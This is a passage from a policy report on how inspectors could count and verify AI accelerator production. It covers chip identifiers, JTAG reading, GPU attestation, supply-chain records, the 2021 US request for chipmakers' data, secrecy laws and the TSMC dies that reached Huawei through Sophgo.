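The factory usually writes the ECID during wafer test. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*, an ECID typically contains the lot, the wafer, the die's position and the version of the test program, and the package test adds more data. Most ECIDs can be read only when the chip has power, but Fucili's 2019 patent application, *Die Identification by Optically Reading Selectively Blowable Fuse Elements*, describes fuses that optical equipment can read.

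Dies get their ECIDs so early that a count of ECIDs can exceed the number of accelerators. The invented lot from the previous section, which yielded 900 accelerators, would have 1,380 ECIDs if the tester numbered every die, or 966 if it numbered only the good ones. The product that Law describes includes a field for whether the die passed, so failed dies may well have numbers too. An accelerator with two logic dies, such as Nvidia's B200, could also have two ECIDs.

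### Reading it through the test port

Engineers can read identifiers from many chips through a standard test port, often called JTAG, whose main use is to check the connections on an assembled circuit board. An older instruction, IDCODE, gives the manufacturer, part number and version, which are the same for every chip of that version. The 2013 revision of the standard, IEEE 1149.1 (IEEE, 2013), added a register for the individual chip's number, or ECID, and an instruction to read it, ECIDCODE.

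The standard is optional, and so are its new instruction and register. A compliant chip may have no ECID, or may have a fused number that only the manufacturer's own software can read. C. J. Clark, who chaired the group that wrote the revision, told IEEE-USA InSight in 2013 that most digital chips could have detailed ECIDs within five years of the standard gaining a foothold. Clark was also chief executive of Intellitech, which sells tools based on the standard, so his forecast is weak evidence about today's accelerators.

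The port has four or five pins and passes data one bit at a time. According to the IEEE working group's page, a reader sends an instruction code, the chip connects the matching register, and the reader shifts out the register's contents. To read an ECID, an inspector would attach an adapter to the test pins on the board, send the code for ECIDCODE, collect the bits and divide them into fields. Clark put the price of a reader at under $250. The inspector wouldn't need to open the chip's package, but would need to open the server to reach the pins and would need the manufacturer's description of the fields to interpret the bits.

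### A 64-bit identifier, field by field

Nvidia's older Tegra chips, which are processors for mobile and embedded devices, show what such a number can contain. A file of start-up code in the repository of QEMU (2022), an open-source project that emulates computer hardware, bears Nvidia's copyright notice and sets out the identifier's layout. The values on the right are invented:

| Field | Bits | Possible values | Example |
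|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | 4 | 0 to 15 | 3 (Tegra 124) |
| Vendor | 4 | 0 to 15 | 1 |
| Fab | 6 | 0 to 63 | 5 |
| Lot | 26 | 0 to 67,108,863 | 38,983,778 (lot N7K2Q) |
| Wafer | 6 | 0 to 63 | 7 |
| X coordinate | 9 | 0 to 511 | 12 |
| Y coordinate | 9 | 0 to 511 | 30 |

The complete identifier in hexadecimal is 311652D8621C181E. The first digit identifies the chip model and the second identifies the vendor. The remaining fields don't line up with whole hexadecimal digits, so a program has to separate them by counting bits.

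The lot code has five characters, each a digit or a letter. The software treats it as a number in base 36, with A standing for 10 and Z for 35:

*N7K2Q = 23 × 36⁴ + 7 × 36³ + 20 × 36² + 2 × 36 + 26 = 38,983,778*

There are 60,466,176 possible codes of this kind, which just fit into 26 bits. The example describes the die at column 12, row 30 of wafer 7 in lot N7K2Q. The layout does not specify which corner of the wafer the coordinates start from, so an inspector could still face the numbering problem that Document 7381 is meant to solve.

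Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a similar 64-bit number, which the company writes during its initial device test. The number uses 24 bits for the lot, 6 for the wafer and 16 for the die's two coordinates, and leaves the other 18 unused. It has no vendor or fab field, so by itself it might not be unique across companies. Microchip's *Signature* describes a serial number that also combines the lot, wafer and coordinates. An inspectorate would need a decoding rule for each family of chips, but could then look up all the chips in much the same way.

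The Tegra file also contains a programming mistake. For the Tegra 210 model, the code sets the chip-model field to 5 but then continues to an instruction that returns zero. Any software that used this function would therefore get the same identifier, zero, for every Tegra 210. The mistake wouldn't affect the fuses, so an inspector who read them directly could still tell the chips apart.

### What the makers have published

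Nvidia's newer automotive processors, Orin and Thor, have a 512-bit ECID. Nvidia's *NvSys Structure Changes* says the greater length is for "improved security" and that the function for reading a hashed ECID used to return only a shortened 128-bit value. Nvidia's *System ECID Information* shows the full value as 128 hexadecimal characters, which software can read if the system's configuration allows it. Neither document lists the fields or names the hash function, so a customer can tell two processors apart but can't tell which lots they came from.

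For data-centre GPUs, Nvidia's standard management tool, nvidia-smi, can report a board serial number that matches the printed one and a separate unique identifier for the GPU. Neither is a lot-and-wafer number like Tegra's. In nacicankaya's view, TSMC almost certainly has a fused identifier for every AI chip it makes, because the practice is so widespread. This inference is reasonable, but an inspector would need to know the identifier's layout and confirm that the factory keeps the matching records.

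Other accelerator designers would have to supply the same information. AMD's Linux driver can report a unique number for each recent AMD GPU, and that number stays the same when the card moves to another machine. A chip balance would need equivalent numbers for Google's TPUs, Amazon's accelerators and Huawei's Ascend chips, along with the rules for interpreting them.

Memory stacks can have their own identifiers. The HBM standard from JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, includes a device-ID register with fields for the manufacturer, the place and week of manufacture, and a serial number. These could help an inspector match the stacks inside an accelerator to a memory maker's deliveries. But the register is read through the stack's test port, which is inside the finished package, so the inspector would probably need the accelerator designer's help.

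### Estimating production from serial numbers

Readable serial numbers can let an outsider estimate production without seeing factory records. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) describes how Allied analysts did this with numbers from captured German tanks.

In the simplest version, a factory numbers its products from 1 up to an unknown total, *N*. An analyst finds *k* of them at random, and the highest number among them is *m*. The total must be at least *m*, and the unseen numbers above *m* should be about as many as in a typical gap between the numbers already found. This gives the estimate:

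*N ≈ m + m/k − 1*

If an analyst finds five products and the highest number is 150, the estimate is 150 + 30 − 1 = 179. With so few products the typical error is about 30, but it shrinks roughly in proportion as the sample grows. The wartime analysts had a harder task, because they first had to work out how German manufacturers assigned their numbers. Their monthly production estimates were nevertheless much better than those from conventional intelligence:

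| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39 per cent too high, but the conventional estimate was more than eight times the true figure. By August 1942, the serial-number estimate was within 5 per cent of the German records.

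The same method would work on accelerators if a foundry numbered the lots of one model in order. Suppose a buyer read the ECIDs of chips from 20 different lots and the highest lot number was 1,400. The formula gives 1,469 lots, or about 1.3 million accelerators at the earlier example's 900 per lot.

Real lot codes may not be in a usable order, and the highest code would then be little help in estimating the total. A foundry might use one sequence for all its customers, in which case the gap between two codes would mostly reflect other companies' wafers. It might also assign codes at random, or use some of the characters for a date or a product.

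Even random lot codes can help estimate the number of lots, because chips from the same lot share a code. If a chip model comes from *L* lots of equal size, two chips chosen at random have about a 1 in *L* chance of coming from the same lot. A sample of 300 chips contains 44,850 pairs. If 30 of those pairs share a lot, the estimate is 44,850 ÷ 30, or about 1,500 lots. The sample would have to be well mixed, because chips that a customer buys together often come from the same lot, which would make the estimate too low.

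Hashing the whole ID removes this clue as well, since two chips from the same lot then have unrelated numbers. But if the original ID is short and its layout is known, an outsider can reverse the hash by trying every possibility. One chip model from one fab, with Tegra's lot codes, 25 wafers per lot and 60 dies per wafer, has about 91 billion possible IDs. A modern GPU could hash all of them within minutes. The manufacturer can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each ID before hashing it.

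A company that hides its lot numbers well deprives inspectors of an independent estimate of how many chips it made. Inspectors could still check individual chips against the company's production record if the company gave them access to it. If customs officers seized a smuggled accelerator whose ID was missing from the record, inspectors would have evidence of an omission once they had ruled out a misread or false number.

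### Copied numbers

A criminal case illustrates how little a printed serial number can prove. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment unsealed in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that three men helped send servers with restricted GPUs to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

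According to the indictment, the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. The law presumes the defendants innocent. If the account is accurate, an inspector who only scanned stickers could have counted servers as present when they were already in China.

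Reading the number electronically would expose a replica with no working chip inside, but not one with a cheap microcontroller wired to the test pins. A plain ECID is the same every time it is read, so the microcontroller could repeat a recorded one. If the inspector relied on the server's own software, altered firmware could supply any number the server's owner chose.

An inspector would notice an ID that appeared twice at the inspected sites, but would see it only once if the real accelerator were at an undeclared site. Semiconductor Engineering considers ECIDs no longer adequate for security for this kind of reason. The alternatives it describes include a cryptographic key and a physically unclonable function, which is a circuit that derives an identity from tiny random differences between dies.

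### A key instead of a number

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs have a private key as well as an identifier. A private key is a secret number used to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how this works on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using Nvidia's patents, its open-source code and their own experiments. Nvidia has a unique device identity key burned into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it.

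Nvidia developed the system for confidential computing, in which cloud customers want to know that they are sending their data to a genuine GPU running approved firmware. An inspector could use the same procedure, called attestation:

1. The inspector's software collects a chain of five certificates. Each certificate is a signed statement about a public key. The chain runs from Nvidia's root certificate through certificates for the GPU model and the provisioning authority to the individual device, and from there to the attestation key that signs its reports.
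2. The software checks every signature against its own copy of the root certificate, so that an altered driver cannot substitute a false one. It also checks with Nvidia's online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The software sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce and up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings.
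5. The software checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia has published for approved firmware.

A recorded reply would fail because it would contain an old nonce. Altered firmware would fail too, since the GPU derives its attestation key partly from measurements of its firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checking software's possible results, including whether the report's signature is valid. If 1,000 modules passed with 1,000 different device certificates, the inspector would have good evidence of 1,000 genuine GPUs, because an owner would need to extract a separate private key to fake each one. Gu and colleagues did not test attacks that open the package and probe the chip, but they consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

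After the memory repair described above, a genuine GPU's measurements no longer match the ones that older drivers expect, and NVIDIA warns that this can cause attestation errors. An inspector would have to repeat the check with newer software before treating a failure as suspicious.

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* cover confidential computing on the H100, H200, H20, H800 and B200, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation reports on the newer Blackwell generation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation system requires data-centre hardware and would not help a user renting a consumer Blackwell card. The paper also notes that attestation does not establish where a machine is.

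A valid signature doesn't show where the GPU is, which is a serious problem for a chip balance. A replica at a declared site could forward the inspector's challenge over a network to a real GPU at a hidden site, then return the GPU's answer. Every signature would be valid and the nonce would be fresh. To prevent this, the inspector could disconnect the server from all networks before the test, or connect equipment directly to the module and check that nothing else was attached.

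### A second count, held by the designer

Device certificates could also help establish how many chips are made. Nvidia runs a certificate system for its hardware called Device Identity Services. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the online service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" when someone submits a certificate's serial number. If Nvidia issues one device certificate for every data-centre GPU, its list of certificates is also a count of those GPUs, held by a company other than the foundry that made them.

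Nvidia doesn't say that it keeps such a list in a form anyone could count. Under the internet standard for these services, "good" may mean only that the issuer has not revoked a certificate with that number, so the service could run without a complete list. But a company that issues certificates for its own hardware has good reason to record them, and an inspectorate could require it to.

The comparison would also depend on when the factory installs the key and the certificate. The invented lot would have 966 certificates if the factory installed one in every good die after wafer test, 918 if it installed one in every package at the start of final test, and 900 if it installed them only in packages that passed. An executive quoted by Semiconductor Engineering says that keys are usually installed at final test in chips in general. An inspector who found 940 certificates for this lot would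 need to know Nvidia's procedure before deciding whether 40 accelerators were missing.

Nvidia issues certificates at the factory for some of its products. It describes separate issuing authorities for each facility that makes its switch trays, and its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network card that receives its device certificate during manufacturing. If GPU certificates work the same way, inspectors could compare certificate totals factory by factory. But someone who controlled one of these authorities could create certificates for chips that Nvidia had never approved or that did not exist.

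A dishonest foundry could not easily make its record match the certificate list without Nvidia's help. The list is a weaker check on Nvidia itself, or on a government that could pressure both companies. It would also cover only Nvidia's chips. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, has written a specification for device identity keys that several vendors could follow. A shared specification would make certificates from different designers easier to compare, provided each designer kept a list and let inspectors count it.

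### Signed handovers

A certificate can identify an accelerator but doesn't record which companies handled it. In a scheme by Zhang and Guin (2019), which nacicankaya summarises, each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ECID together with a record of the handover.

For the example die, the foundry would sign a statement that it had sent die 311652D8621C181E to a particular packager. The packager would sign a similar statement when it sent the finished package to a module assembler, as would the assembler when it sent the module to the server maker. An inspector who later read the ECID could check the signatures in order and find the last company that had acknowledged having the chip. If a copied ECID entered the supply chain, the inspector might find two conflicting sets of handover records for one die.

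The signatures would prevent a company from later denying its own statements and others from forging them. They would not prove that the tray contained the die named in the statement. The receiving company could check this by reading the ECID, or more reliably by challenging the device key if the chip has one. It would also have to refuse any chip that arrived without a signed record. Nacicankaya would combine the scheme with a published commitment to TSMC's full list of chip IDs, so that nobody could change the list unnoticed.

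### Chips that never received an identity

All these methods rely on a number or key written into the chip, and the factory's test program controls whether that happens. If a foundry disabled this step for one lot, the dies would have blank fuses, and the ID records and certificate list would still agree with each other because both would omit those dies. A foundry could also write ordinary-looking ECIDs into the dies and leave those ECIDs out of its database.

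A GPU without a device certificate would fail attestation, but it might still do useful work. The H100 can run with confidential computing switched off, and the owner of a hidden data centre would not need to prove that its GPUs were genuine. The missing certificate would be a practical obstacle only if the chip also had a lock that kept it from working until someone activated it.

In a footnote, nacicankaya calls the secret production of unregistered chips "a somewhat contrived threat model", because it would have required a government to want hidden chips before AI agreements were a serious prospect, and to pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is fair for chips that already exist, but weaker for chips made after an agreement takes effect, when a government planning to cheat would have an obvious reason to want unregistered ones. The ID records could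 not reveal such chips, though a comparison with memory deliveries might.

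## The 2021 US request for chipmakers' data

An inspector could compare a packager's output with a memory maker's deliveries only by using figures that both companies normally keep private. In autumn 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Department of Commerce asked the whole industry for some figures of this kind. Nearly every large chipmaker replied, but TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix withheld their customers' names and either left out stock levels or gave them only in broad categories.

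### What Commerce asked

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, published its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* on 24 September 2021. It gave companies until 8 November to complete a form. The notice has 13 questions for companies that make or supply chips and 13 for companies that buy them, which is presumably why newspapers wrote of 26 questions.

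The bureau asked chipmakers to list their process generations, or nodes, and their annual sales from 2019 to 2021 by end use. For the products with the longest order backlog, it wanted the past month's sales, where the products were fabricated and packaged, and the top three customers with each one's share. For each company's top products, it asked how long each production phase took and how many days of stock the company held, separately for incoming, unfinished and finished goods. It also asked about spare capacity and expansion plans.

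Commerce was looking for bottlenecks and hoarding, so the notice did not ask about wafer starts, yields or chip identifiers. Even complete answers would not have given a production figure for a chip balance. For example, stock reported in days can be converted to a number of chips only if the rate of sale is also known. Thirty days of stock is 30,000 chips for a company that sells 1,000 a day and 3 million for one that sells 100,000. The questions for buyers could have provided a second record of the same sales, but they covered only the chips that each buyer found hardest to get.

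Companies with confidential answers filed one version for the government and a public version with the confidential information removed. Replying was voluntary, but according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on the day of the notice that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to enforce the request.

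### How companies and governments replied

Taiwan and South Korea objected within two weeks. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021), Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs said on 2 October that Taiwanese chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. Days later TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, told reporters that the company would not hand over sensitive information, "particularly client data". An investor also asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from naming its customers to foreign governments. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, raised the request with the US Trade Representative in Paris, and The Korea Times (2021) quotes him as objecting that it was "vast" and included trade secrets.

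Taiwan's government had its own stake in the outcome. According to Hsu and Wang in *TSMC would not reveal confidential customer information to the US*, Kung Ming-hsin, a government minister, sat on TSMC's board and oversaw a state fund that held shares in the company. Kung told legislators that confidentiality agreements bound TSMC. If Taiwan's government had to vouch for TSMC's production record under an AI agreement, other countries might well ask about its ties to the company.

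TSMC filed three documents on 5 November, one public and two for the government only. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) describes the public document, which gave each chip type's share of TSMC's production and revenue in 2019 and 2020 but left out customers, inventories and the main bottlenecks. TSMC said its response contained no customer-specific information, but did not say what the restricted documents contained.

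Samsung and SK Hynix filed by the deadline. Samsung said that its contracts did not allow it to disclose customer information and that it had discussed the omission with Commerce, according to The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). Samsung also left out inventory volumes and marked everything it filed as confidential, according to Kim, Kim and Jung's *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*. SK Hynix made part of its reply public and gave stock by industry, such as computers, instead of by product. According to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021), Commerce had agreed to this kind of grouping as a compromise, letting companies use categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" in place of individual clients.

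Smaller firms were no more open in public. The Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor cited non-disclosure agreements with its customers. Lee and Yang (2021) report in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* that the packager ASE left most columns of its public form blank and attached a data sheet that the public could not open. Kim and colleagues report that the carmakers Hyundai and Kia decided not to reply after consulting the South Korean government.

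The Japan Times reported fears in China that Washington could use material from TSMC and others to sanction Chinese firms. Lee and Yang quote a South Korean analyst, Kim Young-woo, who thought that giving the United States information about Chinese customers would carry geopolitical risks. Another analyst, Sravan Kundojjala, saw little threat and called the replies standard practice, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance*. Kundojjala was probably right about what TSMC filed, since the company withheld customer data. A full list of customers would have been riskier, because it would have gone to the bureau that administers export controls.

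### What Commerce published

In January 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce released *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, a summary of more than 150 replies. According to the summary, buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted had risen by as much as 17 per cent. The worst shortages were in older types, such as microcontrollers made at 40 to 250 nm nodes, which are much older than the nodes used for AI accelerators.

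The summary gives no company's output and no total for chips or wafers. Its closest equivalent to a production figure is that factories had run at over 90 per cent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020. A U.S. Department of Commerce press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, lists a similar figure among the findings of the request. But the summary cites a Semiconductor Industry Association report as the source of its chart of factory use, so Commerce seems to have taken the number from that report and not from the confidential replies.

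Most of the other headline figures are medians, which usually change little when replies are missing or exaggerated. If five buyers hold 2, 3, 4, 6 and 40 days of stock, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the last buyer reports 400. A production total is much more sensitive to individual replies. If TSMC declined to reply, the total would omit almost all the leading accelerators made outside China.

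Commerce praised the quantity and quality of the information but said it was contacting firms that had not replied or whose answers were less comprehensive than their peers'. The summary does not describe any check of the answers against factory records. Chipmakers expected further demands. *US survey findings on chip shortage rattle global chipmakers*, by Park and Do, quotes an industry official who thought Commerce might ask for pricing data next.

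### The 2023 dispute over yields

The next large demand came with money attached. The CHIPS Act of 2022 created a pool of about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States, and in March 2023 Commerce published guides for companies that wanted a subsidy. NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) uses an imaginary factory that makes 5, 7 and 9 nm wafers, with separate assumptions about capacity, utilisation, yield and price for each type. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of Commerce that houses the subsidy office.)

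NIST's *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023) describes a simpler spreadsheet for an optional first application. The applicant enters the number of wafers it expects to sell each month at peak capacity, the price and the years of the ramp-up, but there is no field for yield. In the worked example, the number of wafers rises from 80,000 in the first year of production to 240,000 in the third.

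South Korean companies saw these guides as a demand for their main secrets. KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023) lists yields, operating rates, production volumes and materials among the data applicants would have to submit. In *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria* (Lee and Blanchard, 2023), three industry sources said that disclosing such figures was akin to revealing corporate strategy. President Yoon Suk Yeol complained to the US Trade Representative about the level of detail, and TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said his company could not accept some of the conditions.

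The guides were less rigid than the complaints suggest. NIST told applicants that they were "not bound to follow the specific suggestions", though it also warned that too little detail could lead to further questions and delay. By July 2025, Commerce had awarded 19 companies $30.9 billion in direct funding for 40 projects, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). These awards suggest that the requirements were negotiable or that companies considered the subsidies worth the disclosure, but they don't show how much yield data each company supplied.

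The subsidy data would in any case be poor evidence for a chip balance, because they are forecasts. The spreadsheet's built-in checks test only whether the entries agree with one another, for example whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, so wrong wafer numbers would pass if they were consistent.

### Which fields a chip count needs

In the 2021 dispute the companies mainly protected the customer information in their production records, and in the 2023 dispute they mainly protected the cost and yield information. The table uses the same distinction to group the fields that an inspector of AI chip production might request.

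| Field | Who loses if it leaks | Whether a chip count needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The chip designer, whose rivals learn its orders, and the foundry, which promised secrecy | Not for the total, but it shows whom to ask about the chips next |
| Product | The designer, especially before a launch | Yes, because models differ in performance and in the parts they contain |
| Wafer starts | The foundry and the designer, because starts reveal idle capacity and future supply | Only to test the total |
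| Yield | The foundry or packager, because yield reveals its skill and costs | Only to test the total |
| Die positions | The foundry, because patterns of failed dies can reveal faults in its process | Only to trace individual chips |
| Test data | The foundry and the designer, because measurements reveal speed, power and defects | Pass or fail is enough |
| Shipped units | The designer, because rivals and investors can work out its sales | Yes |

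The test data are the easiest to leave out. A packager's final test may record many measurements for each package, but counting the packages requires only the result and each package's identifier. Die positions matter when an inspector picks an accelerator and asks for its history, so the factory could supply them for a small sample. The production entry can also omit the customer's name if the inspector has another way to learn where the chips went.

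The inputs and losses at each stage are harder to leave out. In the invented lot from earlier, the packager received 966 good dies, lost 66 units in assembly and final test, and shipped 900 accelerators. If it reported only 850 and sent the other 50 to an undeclared buyer, an inspector with no other figures would have no basis for objecting. But an inspector who also knew the dies received and units lost could subtract 66 from 966, get 900, and ask about the missing 50. To hide them, the packager would have to invent 50 more failures, and the inspector could ask to see the scrapped units.

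Those extra fields reveal the yield. An outsider who knows the size of a die can estimate how many fit on a wafer, so wafer starts quickly lead to the number of positions. The lot had 1,500 positions and produced 900 accelerators, an overall yield of 60 per cent. That figure combines four separate rates:

*0.92 (wafers not scrapped) × 0.70 (wafer test) × 0.95 (assembly) × 0.98 (final test) ≈ 0.60*

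A rival foundry would most like to know the 70 per cent yield at wafer test. The overall figure only partly hides it, because the other three rates are close to one. Daum's *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* describes yield as a key indicator of a chip producer's manufacturing capability. Customers could also use the yield figure in price negotiations, since a foundry with a high yield spends less on each good die.

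Memory makers have a further reason to be careful, because one of Lee and Yang's sources said a leak of inventories and prices would hurt them more than foundries, since many devices use the same memory design. A foundry makes a given accelerator die for one designer, who can't easily take the order elsewhere. A memory buyer can more easily play suppliers off against each other, and would do so more confidently if it knew that one had unsold stock. The most useful independent check on a packager is the number of memory stacks delivered to it, and that number comes from companies that have a lot to lose from a leak. An inspector could reduce the risk by asking for quantities but not prices.

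### Contracts and secrecy laws

Much of the information companies withheld in 2021 was confidential under contracts with their customers, who can waive that confidentiality. If an AI agreement required Nvidia or Broadcom to consent to inspection, TSMC could no longer cite its duty of confidentiality to them as a reason to withhold data. Criminal law also protects secrets about manufacturing processes.

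Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to cover the trade secrets of "national core key technologies". Lee and Li, a Taiwanese law firm, quotes the main provision, Article 3, in its newsletter *Announcement of National Core Key Technologies*. It forbids anyone acting for a foreign country, mainland China, a hostile force, or a body controlled by any of them from disclosing such a secret "without authorization or beyond the scope of authorization". The first official list, from December 2023, had 22 items, including wafer-level packaging and the manufacture of chips at 14 nm and below. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) notes that the government added ten more a year later, including AI chip design. In November 2026 the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported a proposal to extend the list from 42 items to 46 by the end of the year.

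Taiwanese courts impose heavy sentences under this law. In April 2026 a court sentenced a former employee of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, to ten years in prison over TSMC's trade secrets (Lai and Chan 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). The court relied on the National Security Act and other statutes, and fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about $4.8 million).

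Article 3 would not necessarily stop an inspection, because its ban on disclosure applies to people who lack authorisation, and TSMC could presumably authorise an inspector to see certain records. The offence also requires both a trade secret and a listed technology. The prosecutor Liu Yi-chun criticised this double requirement in the Taipei Times (2023) because it makes convictions harder. A total of shipped packages is hard to describe as a manufacturing technology, but wafer maps and test measurements from a 3 nm process are much closer to one. An inspector who copied more of those maps and measurements than TSMC had agreed to could be committing a crime.

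Liu preferred South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. The Act matters for AI chips because the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM. As Liu described it, the Act makes it a crime in itself to access a protected core technology without authorisation or to transfer it, and punishes theft more heavily. An agreement would therefore have to settle with both governments which records an inspector may read and who can give permission.

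### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

Companies already give governments some secrets under confidentiality rules. According to NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information*, only people who need a subsidy application for their work may read it, outside contractors sign non-disclosure agreements, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. But the subsidy office may also share the data with the Departments of State, Defense, Homeland Security and Energy and with the Director of National Intelligence. Such rules would not reassure a Chinese company that mainly worried about the US government itself. Under an international chip balance, companies would want to limit what inspectors see in the first place. They could do that with cryptography or with simpler methods.

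The 2021 compromise was to report totals by category, such as "mobile" or "PC". The same approach for AI chips would use "AI accelerators" as the category, but a total can reveal what each customer bought when a category has few customers. If a packager reports one million accelerators and has only two customers for them, a designer that bought 700,000 knows that its rival bought 300,000. The packager could avoid this by giving the total only to the inspectorate, or by combining it with other packagers' totals before anyone publishes it.

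Broad totals are also easier to manipulate. It takes 40 memory stacks to make either five accelerators with eight stacks each or eight accelerators with five. If the inspectorate checked only the total number of stacks, a company that made five of the larger accelerators could claim to have made eight of the smaller ones instead. The best remedy is to report separate totals for each model and each stage: good dies received, stacks used, units lost and packages shipped. The inspectorate would learn the packaging yield for each model, but not the customers' names or the pattern of failures on any wafer.

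On-site reading would let inspectors examine the records in more detail without taking them away. An inspector would sit at a terminal in the factory, look up particular lots and leave with only a note of whether they matched. But the factory controls the terminal and could connect it to a false database prepared for the visit. Without copies, the inspector also can't easily compare two firms' records. Both problems are smaller if the inspector brings outside information, such as the memory maker's delivery total and a list of identifiers read from accelerators in data centres. The factory would not know in advance which chips were on the list, so a false database would need a convincing entry for every chip an inspector might have found. An unrecorded lot would still go undetected unless one of its chips was on the list.

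An auditor with access to the foundry's, packager's and memory maker's records could compare them directly and be allowed to report only whether they agree. However, the United States and China might never accept the same auditor, and one that held copies of all the records would be a very attractive target for spies. It would also resemble the central store of data that the Semiconductor Industry Association called a non-starter. A joint team, with half its members appointed by each side, could avoid some of these problems. The records would stay at each company, and the team would carry only agreed totals from one company to the next. Team members would still remember some of what they read, and a company might have no legal remedy once they had gone home to another country, so the team's access would probably have to exclude detailed process measurements.

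Delay makes many secrets less valuable. A yield from two years ago says little about a foundry's present costs, and last year's orders are no guide to an unannounced product. But the stock of AI chips is growing too fast for a long delay in the production total. If the computing capacity added each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, as Bogaart and colleagues report, and has grown steadily at that rate, then the share of all capacity ever made that dates from the last twelve months is:

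*1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6*

With a one-year delay in reporting, the count would miss 60 per cent of the world's capacity, and with a three-month delay it would miss about 20 per cent. Companies could instead report shipped units promptly and hold back only the yields and wafer maps. They would have to give those records to a custodian at the time, under seal or with a cryptographic commitment, so that nobody could change them before inspectors read them. But by the time inspectors found a false total from the records, the hidden chips could have been running for a year.

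## TSMC dies that reached Huawei, and the 2025 foundry rule

A foundry that reports its shipments promptly and honestly can still mislead an inspector, because it relies on its customers to say what a chip is and who will use it. TSMC seems to have been in this position until 2024, when dies it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, turned out to match those in Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. US export rules barred Huawei from buying such chips. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that prohibits foundries from relying on an unvetted customer's description of an advanced chip.

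### From an Ascend processor back to TSMC

Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in an Ascend 910B. Earlier reports had named SMIC, a Chinese foundry, as the maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Anyone who estimated production from those earlier reports would have counted the dies as part of China's output instead of Taiwan's.

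The die closely resembled one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC told the US and Taiwanese governments, stopped supplying Sophgo and began an internal investigation. According to Verdict, Sophgo denied any link with Huawei, and the US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*.

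The US Department of Commerce also investigated TSMC. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case (carried in SCMP's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*). Export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. Wccftech's *Huawei is still reportedly sourcing chips from TSMC* estimates that the chips bought through Sophgo were worth about $500 million, which would make the maximum fine about $1 billion. The same article states that TSMC was fined, but Reuters described only a possible penalty, and Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how or when the case would end. No fine or settlement seems to have been announced by December 2026, though private negotiations could still be under way.

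### Between two and three million dies

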